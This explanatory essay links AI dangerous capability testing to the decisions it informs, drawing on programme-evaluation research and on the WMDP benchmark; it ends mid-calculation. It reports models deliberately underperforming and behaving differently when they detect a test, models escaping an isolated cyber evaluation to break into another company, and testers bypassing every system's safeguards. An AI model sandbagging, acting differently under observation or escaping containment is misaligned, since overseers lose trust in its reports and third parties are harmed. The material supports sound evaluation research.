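# Matching dangerous capability evaluations to the decisions they inform

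## Dangerous capability evaluations and the decisions they feed

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or can help a person do it. Evaluators worry most about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that carry out AI research or other long projects with nobody directing them. AI companies run these tests on their own models, usually before release. Governments also run them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

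Dangerous capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers push it to its limit. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field, distinguishes them from propensity tests, which measure what a model tends to do by default. A model that declines every question about nerve agents may still be able to answer them. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the research institute CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that a capability becomes dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle between a particular actor and a particular harm. An explanation of uranium enrichment is little help to a lone amateur, who has no centrifuges, but perhaps more help to a state that already has a nuclear industry.

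Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so most tests use a harmless task that resembles the harmful one. In biology, AISI has models design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA with many ordinary uses in genetics. The model must find the right sequences in an online database, join them in the right order and write the result to a text file. In cybersecurity, the standard exercise is "capture the flag", in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. For autonomous AI research, Phuong (2024) described giving a model a machine-learning paper and having it implement the work from scratch in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on Google DeepMind's tests. In each case, the evaluator still has to argue that performance on the harmless task is evidence of ability on the harmful one, a link Phuong called "very rough" at the time.

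### The main forms, from cheap to costly

Question sets are the least expensive kind of evaluation. AISI has two private sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory technique and general knowledge. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience averaged 38% on the biology set, and by 2025 the best models beat that baseline by up to 60%. Question sets measure a model's knowledge and allow comparison with other models, and the comparison is often all a developer needs. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, describes a common shortcut. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that the developer already judged safe, the developer can clear the new model within days without further testing. The shortcut stops working when models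 score so near the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish them.

In automated tasks, the model works as an agent, with a command line or other tools, and a program checks whether it succeeded. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* put the average cost of one long cyber attempt at around $10 and the maximum below $60, so the expense comes from running many tasks many times. Unlike question sets, these tasks can show that a model can complete a chain of steps. They still leave out much of what real attacks involve, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges about capture-the-flag exercises.

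In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model by hand and follow up whatever looks promising. The method is good at finding things a fixed list of questions would miss, and it is the usual way to attack a model's safeguards. AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort as the other. Red-teaming can establish that a weakness exists, but it is much worse at estimating how often an ordinary attacker would find it.

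An uplift trial, the most expensive form of evaluation, is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. The result depends heavily on the task. In AISI's study, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) likewise found that models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. But in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory attempting harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

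The trial is evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of roughly 19% and 40%, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their post hoc pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This kind of evidence also arrives slowly. Two new models came out while participants were still working in the lab, and the results appeared six months after the last session. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such studies periodically to gauge the risk from AI models in general, since running one for every release may not be feasible.

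### Elicitation and what a low score means

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance during a test. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: better prompts, access to tools such as a Python interpreter, generating several answers and keeping the best, and "scaffolds", programs that lead the model through repeated rounds of planning and correction. These techniques can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power. Phuong reported that a few weeks of such work at DeepMind raised scores by about another 30%.

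Results also depend on how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) testers allow per attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measured the length of cyber task, in hours of skilled human work, that leading models complete 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the same model. But on a set of healthcare questions, raising the limit above the usual level did not improve results, so the size of the error from a low limit depends on the subject. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, reasonably concludes that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it applies only to one testing configuration.

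How hard evaluators should try to draw out a model's capabilities depends on which attackers they are worried about, because an intelligence service will build a scaffold around the model and a teenager with a chatbot will not. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match the effort that the relevant attackers could realistically make, and to add some margin because outsiders keep finding better techniques after a model is released.

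A model may also score low because it refused the questions, which is why some developers keep "low-refusal" versions for testing only. Or it may have underperformed on purpose. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

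If a model's true success rate on a task is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds one time in four will fail ten straight attempts about 6% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that it can't do the task. To conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 straight failures. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi worked out tests of this kind in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* and applied them to published evaluations. They found that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them. A single success shows that a model can do the task, so the field's typical error is the false negative, a result that indicates a danger is absent when it is present.

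### Testing with and without safeguards

Safeguards reduce the harm a capable model can do. These are trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, access limits, and security against theft. A test of the model without safeguards estimates what an attacker could do after getting past all of them through trickery, retraining or theft. A test of the model with its safeguards estimates what an attacker can get from the product as sold. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers need both tests, and matches the four possible pairs of results to release choices.

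If the bare model lacks the dangerous ability and the finished one refuses reliably, the developer can probably offer it online or even publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model. If the ability is missing but the refusals are weak, release may still be safe, though the developer knows that the next, stronger model will need better safeguards. If the ability is present and the refusals are strong, the developer may be able to offer a controlled online service but must not publish the weights. If the ability is present and the refusals are weak, the developer should not deploy the model until the safeguards improve.

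A small demonstration in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), by the same researchers, shows that a capability score alone cannot measure a model's overall risk. Two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, both scored between 70% and 75% on a set of chemistry questions. When the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for this kind of testing, adds that a score for the harmfulness of a model's answers covers only the requests it answered, so that score cannot measure overall risk either.

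Outside evaluators often cannot run the first kind of test. AISI can switch off a model's filters because companies treat it as a trusted partner. Many others get limited access and little information or time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

### From a score to a decision

Developers tie evaluation results to action by setting capability thresholds in advance. If a model reaches a threshold, they must strengthen safeguards or halt. A typical threshold is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies, found that developers commit to testing whether a model is approaching such thresholds, to protecting its weights and limiting misuse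 if it is, and to stopping development or deployment if those measures fall short. Because thresholds describe real-world abilities and tests produce scores, someone has to judge which score means a model has reached the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum calls this one of the hardest parts of the work and leaves detailed guidance on it to the future.

Several decisions may hang on the result, and different people make them.

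| Decision | Who decides | When | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the training | The team training the model | Repeatedly, during training | A score that moves when the ability has not |
| Continue or pause training | Executives with authority to stop the run | At intervals during training | Missing an ability that is dangerous before any release |
| Use the model inside the company | Company leadership | Before staff or automated agents get access | Missing an ability to break out of, or misuse, internal systems |
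| Release it, and with which safeguards | Executives who formally accept the remaining risk | In the days or weeks before launch | Missing a dangerous ability, or trusting a safeguard that attackers can defeat |
| Act as a regulator | A government agency or legislature | Before or after release, across many companies | Taking a weak negative result as proof of safety |

The team training the model can tolerate a noisy test because it will soon run another. But it cannot use a test that rewards the wrong change, such as one the model learns to fail while keeping the knowledge being tested.

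The abilities that matter when deciding whether to continue training are those that can cause harm even if the model has no customers. The Frontier Model Forum names autonomy, deception, and skills valuable enough that a sophisticated thief would steal the weights to get them. Testing whether a model helps amateurs cause harm can wait until closer to launch, since amateurs have no access before then. The same reasoning applies to internal use, which can also cause harm without a public release. Internal use drew less attention until July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every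 three months or on another reasonable schedule.

At release, most developers treat a missed capability as a worse mistake than a false alarm. The Forum's stated reason is that a miss is worse than having to do additional testing. This is convincing when a false alarm leads only to more testing. A false alarm does more harm if it leads the developer to withhold the model, because a model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people trying to fix them. A miss is more serious when the developer publishes the model's weights, because it cannot recall them, whereas it can restrict an online service the same afternoon.

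A regulator is the furthest removed from the testing. It has to compare companies that may run and score the same benchmark differently, and it may depend on their cooperation. For example, the United States framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which the White House finalised in August 2026, is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

### One score for several decisions

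These decisions call for different tests, but developers often reuse the same ones. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the benchmarks used to compare a finished model with its predecessors can also be used to monitor training. The common benchmarks it lists include SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, as a sign of potential for autonomous work. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a similar overlap for propensity tests, whose results help determine whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to deploy with it, and what the next round of safety training should address.

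Sometimes a test wasn't designed for any of the decisions it informs. Hong and colleagues point out that the two best-known biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, measure factual knowledge and performance on short tasks, using questions that experts wrote in technical language. People often read the scores as predictions of how much a model would help a novice. But in the laboratory, novices with access to models chosen partly for their high benchmark scores rated YouTube as more useful than any of the models.

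Reuse can also spoil a sound test. Once a training team has adjusted a model against a set of questions, a good result on those questions is poor evidence for the executive deciding on release, who needs a test the team has not been working towards. A slow, thorough trial might satisfy that executive, but it is no help to engineers who need an answer within days. Programme evaluators, who assess public programmes such as schooling and health schemes, make the same distinction between formative evaluation, which helps people improve something while they are still making it, and summative evaluation, which judges it once it is finished or stable.

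## What programme evaluation says about purpose, users and use

The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced the terms "formative" and "summative" in 1967, in work on evaluating school curricula. He defined a summative evaluation as one for someone outside a programme, such as a funder deciding whether to expand, keep, change or close it. Michael Quinn Patton's *Intended Uses of Findings* (2008) quotes Scriven's summary of the difference: a summative evaluator sets out to report on a programme, "not to report to it".

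Scriven wrote in 1996 that whether an evaluation is formative or summative depends mainly on how someone uses it. He rejected the view, which people often hold, that experiments and outcome measures are summative while interviews and observation are formative. A controlled experiment is formative if staff use its results to redesign next year's programme, and interviews are summative if a funder stops paying because of them. Similarly, a set of biology questions given to an AI model is formative when a training team uses the scores to choose between two versions of the model, and summative when an executive uses them to approve a release.

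One method can be used both to judge a programme and to improve it, but in Patton's experience the same data seldom serve both purposes well. In the 1970s Hawaii's education department commissioned an evaluation of a scheme in which three teachers shared two classes. Two teams of evaluators tossed a coin to decide which would argue for keeping the scheme and which for ending it. During the fieldwork some of the evaluators came to think the question was too narrow. Many of the people they met wanted advice on making the scheme cheaper and better, and doubted that anyone could end something so popular. The evaluation's director kept to the original question because legislators, the state board and the superintendent had to answer it. Most of those officials said afterwards that they had got the information they wanted, and they ended the scheme. The director thought advice on improvement would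 have muddled their decision. He was probably right about the officials, but the people who wanted to improve the scheme got much less from the evaluation.

A formative evaluation can also become summative without anyone planning it. The evaluators of the Saturn School in Saint Paul, Minnesota, had agreed to three years of formative work before two years of summative work. An internal report that mentioned low test scores then reached the newspapers, and district officials forced changes on the school years ahead of schedule. Staff who had talked openly about problems felt betrayed. An AI company could have the same problem if outsiders start to judge it on the tests its engineers use to find weaknesses, since the engineers would then have a reason to look less hard.

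### Purposes beyond improving and judging

Later writers found two categories too few. In 1997, Eleanor Chelimsky, who led programme evaluation at the US General Accounting Office, distinguished three purposes of evaluation: accountability, development and knowledge. Evaluation for accountability shows whether public money produced results. Evaluation for development helps institutions work better, and evaluation for knowledge deepens understanding of a problem and of what can be done about it. She sorted evaluations this way because an evaluation's purpose determines how people can expect to use it.

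Patton's list has six purposes. The first three columns below follow his account, and the last gives a matching question about dangerous capabilities.

| Purpose | Questions that mark it | Usual users | A matching question about an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | Did it work? Should it continue, grow or end? | Funders, boards, policymakers | Should the company release this model? |
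| Improvement | What works, for whom, and what needs fixing? | Staff and managers | Which change in training reduced the dangerous ability? |
| Accountability | Did the money go where it should? Did the programme meet its targets? | Legislators, funders, executives with oversight | Did the company run the tests that its policy promised? |
| Monitoring | Are the indicators moving? Where are the bottlenecks? | Managers | Are scores approaching a capability threshold? |
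| Development | What has changed around the programme, and how should it adapt? | People building something new in unsettled conditions | Do the tests still fit, now that the model has new tools? |
| Knowledge | What holds true across many programmes? | Designers, scholars, policymakers | How much do current models help novices in general? |

Evaluations for accountability look similar to evaluations for overall judgement, but an accountability report usually gives only the gap between a target and a result, and rarely explains it. The funder then can't tell whether to cut the budget as a punishment or raise it as a remedy. Similarly, a company may be able to show that it ran every test on its list without establishing whether the model is safe to release.

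Monitoring and accountability often share indicators, but Patton separates them because their users differ. Managers want enough detail to know where to look, whereas funders want an overview. A system built for both tends to shift towards serving the funders, because they have more power over the people entering the data.

Patton added development to the formative and summative purposes of evaluation after a client refused to stop changing its programme. In *Evaluation Focus Options*, Patton (2008) recounts that he had a five-year contract with a leadership programme, half of it formative and half summative. At the midpoint he told the staff to stop making changes so that he could measure a fixed programme. They were aghast, because they thought constant adaptation was what they had learned to do well. AI developers are in a similar position once a model is public, since they keep changing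 the safeguards and tools around it, so a summative verdict covers only one version at one date.

### Intended use by intended users

In utilization-focused evaluation, Patton judges an evaluation by whether particular people use it as they planned to. He summarises the aim as "intended use by intended users". In practice, the approach is a procedure the evaluator works through before collecting any data.

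The evaluator begins by naming the users. Patton (2000), in *Utilization-Focused Evaluation*, says these must be specific people, because organisations don't read reports or act on them. "The regulator" or "the company" is too vague. A primary intended user is someone who has responsibility for acting on the findings, cares about them, and has time to take part throughout. Patton calls turnover among these people the approach's Achilles heel. Someone who joins late as a replacement seldom wants to know the same things, so Patton recommends working with a group rather than one person.

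The next step is to name the decision and its date. The evaluator asks what the findings are supposed to influence, when the users will decide, what else will influence them, and how far they have already made up their minds. If there is no decision, the purpose may be to gain knowledge, or there may be no reason to evaluate. Patton once had a client who wouldn't choose a purpose, so he drew up a "maybe design" that covered every purpose and put a price on each part. To Patton's relief, the client decided not to have an evaluation.

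The users then agree which results would change the decision, and they and the evaluator choose methods that could produce such results in time. For a dangerous capability evaluation, they might agree that a named executive will decide on 1 June whether to offer a model online, and will wait for stronger filters if novices with the model complete a laboratory task twice as often as novices without it. The designers can use that rule to work out how small an effect the trial must detect, and therefore how many people to recruit. The plan can still fail if too few people finish the tasks, as happened in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

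The *Utilization-Focused Evaluation (U-FE) Checklist* (Patton, 2002) recommends a rehearsal after a design is proposed but before anyone collects data. The evaluator invents realistic findings of the kind the design would produce, good and bad, and asks the users to interpret them. If the users would do the same thing whatever the findings, the evaluator needs to change the design or drop the evaluation. At the end of the rehearsal, the users decide explicitly whether the evaluation is worth its cost.

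Patton's best example of the whole sequence is the evaluation of a computer-based literacy centre in Saint Paul, a three-year pilot that cost $1.3 million. The intended users were the superintendent, senior school officials and the school board, who would decide whether to make the centre permanent. An evaluator on the centre's staff spent 16 months on formative work. Two independent university researchers then found that learners made gains in reading and mathematics, while a control group made none. They delivered their report six months before the pilot ended, in time for the decision, and the district kept the centre. The evaluation cost $70,300, a little over 5% of the pilot's budget.

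Applying Patton's procedure to AI raises a conflict of interest, because it gives the person who decides on a release a say in the questions and methods, and that person often works for the company that profits from the release. Patton's own account partly addresses this. For a national evaluation of food stamps with Congress as the user, he says that credibility would depend heavily on the evaluator's independence. He also cites Chinese officials who both counted the fish catch and had to meet targets for increasing it, and who exaggerated the count. A sensible division for AI would let the executive say which decision is coming and what evidence would change it, while someone with no stake in the launch runs and scores the test. The agreed cut-off also needs an outside check, because an executive who wants to launch could set it where no model is likely to reach it.

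### What people do with findings

Evaluation researchers distinguish several uses of findings. In instrumental use, findings directly inform an identifiable action. Patton's example is a school board that stops funding D.A.R.E., a drug education programme taught by police officers, after an evaluation finds no effect on pupils' drug use. In conceptual use, findings change how people understand a programme, but no particular decision follows. One health manager told Patton's team that an evaluation had changed how staff thought about their work more than what they did.

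Symbolic use is a show of support for evaluation by people who don't intend to take it seriously. Legitimative use means using findings to justify a decision already made, or made without regard to the evidence. Mechanical use means carrying out an evaluation only because a rule requires it. Patton saw this among US federal programmes that had to complete the Program Assessment Rating Tool, a 25-item questionnaire that produced a public rating. A manager who treats evaluation this way asks the evaluator how to raise the score, and has no interest in improving the programme or deciding anything about it.

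The same ratings show how hard it can be to tell from outside which kind of use is happening. The White House proposed cutting or eliminating 154 programmes in its 2006 budget, saying they were not getting results. OMB Watch, a non-profit group, found that more than two-thirds of these programmes had never received a rating. More than 38% of the 85 programmes with the top rating also faced proposed cuts. Patton doesn't think ratings should determine budgets automatically, since a weak programme may need more money. He criticises the administration for saying its decisions followed the results when they didn't.

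Readers of a published AI test report face the same difficulty, because they cannot tell from the scores whether the company delayed its launch until the results came in or fixed the date first and ran the tests afterwards. A dated record of who was going to decide, and what result would have stopped them, would help distinguish the two cases. Patton also suggests looking at whether an organisation gives evaluation a reasonable budget and enough time.

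He also worries about overuse, which means treating weak findings as definitive. The negative findings that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi criticised are an example from AI.

### How often findings change a decision

Carol Weiss, one of the first people to study the use of evaluations, doubted that findings often settle decisions. In 1972 she concluded from a review of experience that evaluations had generally not influenced programme decisions significantly, and in a 1987 address she said that their influence had not noticeably increased. She argued that even major decisions usually build up through small steps, and that officials rarely weigh the evidence and choose at a single moment. In her view, findings work more slowly, by casting doubt on assumptions, bringing in new ideas and altering priorities, a process she called "enlightenment". If she is right, a procedure that begins by naming a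 decision and a date is designed for a single moment of choice that seldom occurs.

Patton's own research gives her a good deal of support. In the 1970s he and his students interviewed decision-makers and evaluators about 20 evaluations of federal health programmes. Of those who answered, 78% of decision-makers and 90% of evaluators said that the evaluation had affected the programme, while 80% of decision-makers and 70% of evaluators reported effects beyond it, such as on legislation or general thinking. But none of the 20 evaluations had led directly and immediately to a major decision. In the most dramatic case, officials closed a pilot programme after a negative evaluation, and the administrator estimated that the evaluation accounted for about a third of the decision. More often, findings confirmed what people already suspected or gave them the confidence to go ahead.

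These percentages come from a small sample and rely on people's memories. Patton's team let respondents define impact for themselves, which partly explains why the figures are so much higher than Weiss's conclusion would suggest. The evaluators were also judging the influence of their own work.

Shea's larger 1991 study, which Patton summarises, followed up 332 Canadian programme evaluations. Respondents reported instrumental use in 55% of cases and conceptual use in 65%, so at least a fifth involved both. Still, evaluations with more instrumental use tended to have less conceptual use. Evaluators who had identified specific decision-makers to take responsibility for using the findings reported significantly more instrumental use. So did those who had spent more hours with programme staff.

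Shea's result is the closest thing here to a test of Patton's procedure. It is encouraging, but it is a correlation based on reports from people involved. A manager who already wants the findings is easy to identify and happy to spend time with the evaluator, and would probably have used the findings anyway.

Patton accepts that findings usually have small effects. He replies to Weiss that nobody in the 20 health evaluations had thought carefully about use before the results arrived, so the study shows what happens when people leave that thinking until the end. He says that pressing decision-makers about use during design can significantly increase an evaluation's influence. His evidence is his own practice and cases such as the literacy centre, which is weaker evidence than a comparison would provide. He adds that his procedure doesn't require a decision, because users can choose conceptual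 use as the goal, provided they do so knowingly.

The disagreement looks different depending on what a dangerous capability evaluation is used for. A model release is unusually close to the kind of event Weiss thought rare, with a date, a few people who can block it, and evidence that arrives just beforehand. Legislation is much more like the slow process she described. A trial that comes too late to inform decisions about any particular model may still change what officials believe about AI and biology, and that may be its main value.

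People can also use an evaluation as planned and still go wrong. The Packard Foundation, a US charity, paid for a trial of a scheme that sent visitors to the homes of parents with young children. The evaluators found strong benefits on almost every measure, so the foundation expanded the scheme and commissioned a larger randomised study. By the late 1990s, results from several home-visiting programmes showed small benefits for families who had received all the planned visits, and very few for enrolled families overall. It took a decade of further studies to learn that the general approach was weaker than the first evaluation had suggested.

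### When a test is worth running

A developer can use arithmetic to do the rehearsal that Patton recommends. Suppose the developer is about to release a model and thinks there is a 20% chance that it has a dangerous ability. Releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards would cause a loss of 100 units. The safeguards cost 5 units and prevent that loss completely. With no test, the expected loss is 20 units (20% of 100) without the safeguards and 5 units with them, so the developer should add them.

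Suppose there is now a test, and the developer uses the safeguards only if the result is positive. The test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless models it clears. The table compares two tests, both with a specificity of 90%.

| Situation | Chance with 95% sensitivity | Expected loss | Chance with 80% sensitivity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
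| Dangerous, test positive | 19% | 0.95 | 16% | 0.80 |
| Dangerous, test negative | 1% | 1.00 | 4% | 4.00 |
| Harmless, test positive | 8% | 0.40 | 8% | 0.40 |
| Harmless, test negative | 72% | 0 | 72% | 0 |
| Total | | 2.35 | | 5.20 |

The first test cuts the expected loss from 5 to 2.35, so the developer should be willing to pay up to 2.65 for it. Following the second test gives an expected loss of 5.2, which is worse than ignoring it and using the safeguards every time. Safeguards costing 5 are worthwhile whenever the chance of a loss of 100 is above 5%, and after a negative result from the second test, the chance of danger is still about 5.3%. The developer should therefore use the safeguards whatever the result, and a test that can't change the decision is worthless for this gate. With these numbers, a test needs a sensitivity of about 81% to be worth anything.

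That figure depends on the decision as well as the test. If a miss caused a loss of 50 instead of 100, perhaps because the developer could quickly restrict an online service, following the weaker test would reduce the expected loss from 5 to 3.2. The same test could then be useful for deciding on an online release but not for deciding whether to publish the model's weights. The figure also depends on how likely the developer thought danger was before testing. If that estimate were 50%, following even the better test would lead to a slightly higher expected loss than using the safeguards every time.

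Real cases are harder because nobody has a large collection of models known to be dangerous on which to measure a test's sensitivity, and safeguards don't prevent every loss. Some people would also refuse to average a catastrophe with other outcomes. But an evaluator can still ask the executive how likely danger would have to be to justify the safeguards, and whether any result from the proposed test would bring the estimated likelihood below that level.

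The weaker test might still be valuable to the team training the model. Suppose it consists of 200 questions, and the team wants to compare two checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training. If both score near 50%, the standard error of each score is about 3.5 percentage points, and the standard error of the gap between them is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.05, or 5 points.

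A gap of 10 points is therefore twice its standard error, which is reasonable evidence of a real difference in scores. If the true gap is 10 points, the checkpoint with the higher true score will come out ahead about 98% of the time. This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, and giving both checkpoints the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise. The team can choose between the checkpoints without knowing whether either is dangerous, but the score must keep tracking the ability, and training against the test can stop it from doing so.

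### What AI reporting proposals ask for

In 2025 and 2026 several groups of AI researchers proposed standard ways to describe evaluations. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) list an evaluation's objective, such as tracking progress, estimating risk or giving assurance of safety, among the things to record. They warn that evaluators' habits may not match what decision-makers need to know, but their framework has no entry for an evaluation's audience or the decision it informs.

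*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to programme evaluation. Its form has 27 questions, including one on purpose, and it describes four purposes with different users. Engineers developing a model need speed and detailed diagnosis. People choosing between models need standardised comparisons. Operators and regulators judging whether a model is ready for use need caution and good coverage of rare failures. Researchers need sound theory and results that others can reproduce. Bordes and colleagues recognise that one evaluation may serve several purposes and that the design priorities often conflict.

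Their form has no entry for who will decide what, by when, or which result would change the decision. In the three worked examples, all well-known benchmarks, the purpose is given as "research", with "model selection" added for one. These labels may fairly describe why people built the benchmarks, but an executive can't tell from them whether a score is good enough evidence for a release.

Filling in another form also takes work, so evaluators may not do it. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, therefore built a system that gathers most of its information from existing sources. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Readers can choose a technical view or a plain-language summary for regulators and other non-specialists. The summary states what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended audience. It describes the benchmark in general,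 so a particular release decision would need its own record.

The same system shows how little developers and other evaluators currently report. For 96.5% of results, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The median benchmark had about 11% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so a reader usually has no second measurement to compare.

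The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) starts from the decision instead. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes it as a source of evidence for leaders who must decide whether and how to use AI in their own organisations. Such a leader might ask whether a tool saves staff time or creates extra work. FRAME plans to have large panels of people use commercial AI systems on realistic tasks, and to turn the observations into indicators that organisations can compare. It is a programme of trials rather than a reporting form, and its organisers were still building it when Schwartz and Waters wrote the paper. Its main questions concern everyday use, although the plans include safe stand-in tasks for high-stakes risks.

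Even a clear statement of intended use can't control how people respond to results after publication. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies, customers, funders, regulators and journalists all respond to the same benchmark scores, and how companies then change what they work on. Decades earlier, the social scientist Donald Campbell warned that people tend to corrupt an indicator once important decisions depend on it.

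Keeping the test private is a common precaution. Dave and colleagues explored it in a simulation with six AI companies and 13 benchmarks. They measured the gap between a model's published score and how well it served the customers whose needs the benchmark most closely matched. Replacing public tests with private ones narrowed the gap on 10 benchmarks and widened it on the other three.

One of the three was a test of clinical reasoning. The public version mainly rewarded medical knowledge, while the private version gave more credit for general reasoning, which the simulated companies were already good at. Scores rose, but the models served customers no better. The result depends on how the researchers set up the simulation, and they present it as a hypothesis to check against real benchmarks. They also left out the internal tests that developers use for their own capability thresholds. The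 result is still a useful warning that a private test can differ from the public one in what it rewards, not just in who has seen the questions.

None of these proposals comes with evidence that stating a purpose, an audience or a decision leads to better decisions. Bordes and colleagues show that their form can describe three different benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues' interviewees generally liked Evaluation Cards, and one called the time saved "huge", but the team has left systematic user testing for later. Researchers could easily test this by giving officials or executives the same test results, with and without a statement of the decision they were meant to inform, and comparing how often each group notices when the evidence is too weak for that decision. Shea's Canadian study offers some indirect support, since naming a responsible decision-maker was associated with more use of the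 findings. However, the study measured use, which is easier to count than whether people decided well.

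## Tests used to guide training: WMDP and checkpoint evaluations

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed using its scores both to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has and to judge "unlearning" methods, which try to remove that knowledge from a trained model. At the time, most tests of dangerous knowledge were private to the companies that ran them, so outsiders working on unlearning had no common measure of success.

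The specialists who wrote the questions first described how an attack would unfold. For a cyberattack, they used four stages, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of it after breaking in. They then asked what an attacker would need to know at each stage. Publishing real weapons information would have helped attackers, so the questions cover material close to it, such as a neighbouring topic or an earlier step in the research. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. In biology and chemistry, two more experts checked for sensitive content. The test had 4,157 questions with four options each and cost more than $200,000.

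According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to turn its knowledge into a working plan. A low score is therefore more informative, and it is also what a team working on unlearning is trying to produce. The Frontier Model Forum lists WMDP among the benchmarks developers commonly use to compare a new model with older ones, so a score that researchers have learned to lower can also count as evidence before a release.

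### Unlearning and its first results

Li and colleagues tried out their test with an unlearning method of their own, CUT. It works on a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it reads. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = forget term + α × retain term

The forget term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards those of a model acting as a novice. The retain term penalises any change in the activations on ordinary text from Wikipedia, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The team didn't train on the WMDP questions. For biology, it used a collection of the research papers that the experts had drawn on to write the questions.

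The table gives accuracy before and after CUT for two open models of the time. Guessing would score 25%. MMLU is a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

These models are long out of date, and their scores matter now only as a record of how researchers used the test. MMLU scores fell only slightly overall, but they fell sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the hazardous ones. Those drops are a harm because knowledge of these subjects is useful to doctors and to people defending networks.

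The team could partly check whether the improvement went beyond the published questions, because it had set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release when it wrote the test. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that CUT also affected knowledge more hazardous than the public questions cover. But the private questions came from the same project and had the same format, so they couldn't show whether the models had become worse at other kinds of tasks.

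### Why repeated selection flatters a score

A team that uses such a test to guide training saves a checkpoint, tests it, and then changes something, such as removing documents from the training data or giving the forget term more weight. After training again, it runs the same test on the new checkpoint. If the hazard score has fallen and the general scores have held up, it keeps the change and tries another. Li and colleagues did a small version of this when they searched through many settings for each unlearning method and compared the results on WMDP and MMLU.

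Part of the improvement is luck. Suppose a team tries 20 changes and tests each resulting checkpoint on 200 questions. The checkpoints' true scores vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and chance adds an independent error of about 3.5 points to each measurement. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of

√(2² + 3.5²) ≈ 4 points.

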